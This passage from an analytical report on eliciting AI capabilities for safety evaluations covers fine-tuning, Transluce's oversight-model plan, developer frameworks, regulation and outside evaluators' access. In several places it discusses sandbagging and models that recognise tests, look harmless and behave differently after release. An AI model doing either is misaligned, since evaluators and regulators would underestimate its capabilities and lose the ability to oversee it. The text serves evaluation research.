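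If scores from prompts and scaffolds have levelled off, the evaluator can also fine-tune the target model on a few answers written by experts and test it on new questions. A large jump in score would show that the prompting had limited the earlier results. Fine-tuning also guards against a target that sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, which would produce a flat curve whoever did the eliciting. Tests on models with known hidden abilities can show whether the procedure would catch sandbagging.

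### Training models to elicit

None of these corrections improves the eliciting models. Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for examining AI systems, wants to train better ones. In Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* (July 2026), co-founder Jacob Steinhardt proposes training a model on a huge number of experiments on the target, so that it learns which inputs produce which behaviour. This extends the investigator agents described earlier.

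The plan has four main stages:

1. An AI assistant reads research papers and turns the experiments in them into about 100,000 short programs. Each program changes something about the target, such as its prompt or training data, and measures the result.
2. The researchers run every program with about 10,000 different inputs, which gives roughly a billion records.
3. The specialist model learns to predict any part of a record from the rest. If the record gives the result first and the input afterwards, the model has to work out which input would have caused that result, and this is what elicitation requires.
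4. Reinforcement learning then teaches the specialist to search over several attempts for rare behaviour that a single guess would miss.

Transluce hopes that this will separate skill at oversight from general ability, so that evaluators wouldn't need a model as capable as the target. *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding*, an earlier essay by one of its founders, offers some evidence. A specialist trained from the small Llama-8B did better than GPT-4 at explaining what makes individual units inside a network respond. The researchers scored the explanations by how well they predicted the real responses, rather than by how plausible they sounded. But explaining a unit is very different from getting a target model to complete a long cyberattack, and the result doesn't show that a small specialist could do that.

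The essay's main argument is that oversight is hard to do but easy to check. For example, it may be difficult to find a prompt that makes a coding assistant insert malware, but once it is found, anyone can run it and look at the code. A commenter asked what happens when checking is hard too, as with sandbagging on safety research, and the author replied that complicated properties should break down into simpler ones that people can verify. That may work for a program with a hidden flaw, but it is less convincing for a laboratory plan whose steps each look sound and yet fail together.

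Transluce is right that its training data can never be wrong, because each record contains what actually happened when the program ran, but many of the programs rely on a judge model. In the plan's example of a sandbagging test, the target answers with and without a label that marks the task as a safety evaluation, and Qwen3-32B rates the skill of each answer from 0 to 10. The record contains Qwen's actual ratings, but if the target's best work is too advanced for Qwen to recognise, the specialist will learn to elicit work that Qwen rates highly instead.

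Cost is another obstacle because the specialist learns about one particular target. Evaluators might have to repeat many of the experiments for a new frontier model, just when they have the least time. Steinhardt planned to test the idea early with about 10,000 records and models of one to eight billion parameters, and to scale up only if results improved. By September he had trained much larger models. His talk *Oversight Foundation Models* (Steinhardt, 2026) reported training assistants with up to 1.1 trillion parameters and measuring how performance on behaviour elicitation changes with scale, but the abstract gives no performance figures. Even good figures would mostly concern finding unwanted behaviour, such as harmful advice. Eliciting the best performance on a dangerous task would need a separate test.

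### What the rules require

Developers set most of the rules on elicitation themselves. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets capability thresholds that trigger safeguards. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that the framework treats any one-time elicitation of a frontier model as a lower bound. OpenAI planned to combine "Scalable Evaluations", which take few resources, with rarer, more rigorous "Deep Dives". The framework also lists areas, including sandbagging, where the company was still developing its elicitation techniques.

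Treating the result as a lower bound is sensible, but it doesn't tell an evaluator how much higher the true capability might be. The same commentary points out that the framework gives no details of the capability evaluations. The framework therefore sets no standard for how skilled an eliciting model must be. OpenAI still has to decide whether its models reach a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. This is a claim about what the models can't do, so it needs an upper bound on their capability.

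In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. A safety case would be a natural place to state which model did the eliciting and how the developer checked its work.

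*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, including whether the company justifies its elicitation as a match for threat actors' efforts. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had the highest overall score, at only 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure whether a company has written down a commitment, so they don't show how well any company elicits in practice. Anthropic's risk update on Mythos Preview, described earlier, is more informative about how well Anthropic does.

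Two laws give these documents more weight. A company can show that it complies with the EU AI Act by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Stelling and colleagues warn that it is unclear what would count as a violation, and that vague wording makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. They mention no commitment about elicitation by AI models in their main findings.

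A rule requiring elicitation to match an attacker's efforts would cover automated elicitation without mentioning it. But a regulator could enforce the rule only if the developer disclosed which eliciting models it used, what they could change, how much they spent and how their results compared with an expert team's. Otherwise, a developer could report thousands of automated attempts as thorough elicitation, and outsiders couldn't tell that the eliciting model was too weak.

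### What outside evaluators need

An outside evaluator can prompt a target and build a scaffold through the same interface that customers use. Most of the stronger corrections need more access. Fine-tuning on expert answers requires a way to train the target, and Transluce's reinforcement learning requires the target's output probabilities. Fixing a harness may also require seeing the target's private reasoning or knowing how the developer trained it, as with the memory problem on ARC-AGI-3.

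Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, also argues for deeper access, including to a model's internals. Its main concern is that a model could recognise a test, appear harmless, and behave differently after release. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) similarly argue for going beyond tests that use only inputs and outputs, and discuss how to do so remotely while protecting the developer's data.

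*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators also need to keep held-out tests private. Automated elicitation makes this harder, because the eliciting model reads the tuning tasks and may keep detailed records of them. If it runs on the developer's servers, the developer could learn what the test covers, and if it runs elsewhere, the target model's outputs have to leave the developer's control.

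Time may limit outside evaluators as much as access does. Some get no time before release, some get less than a week, and a few get more than 20 working days. METR's manual procedure alone would take about 20 working days. An evaluator with less than a week will have to rely heavily on automated elicitation and will have little chance to have experts check what the automation missed.
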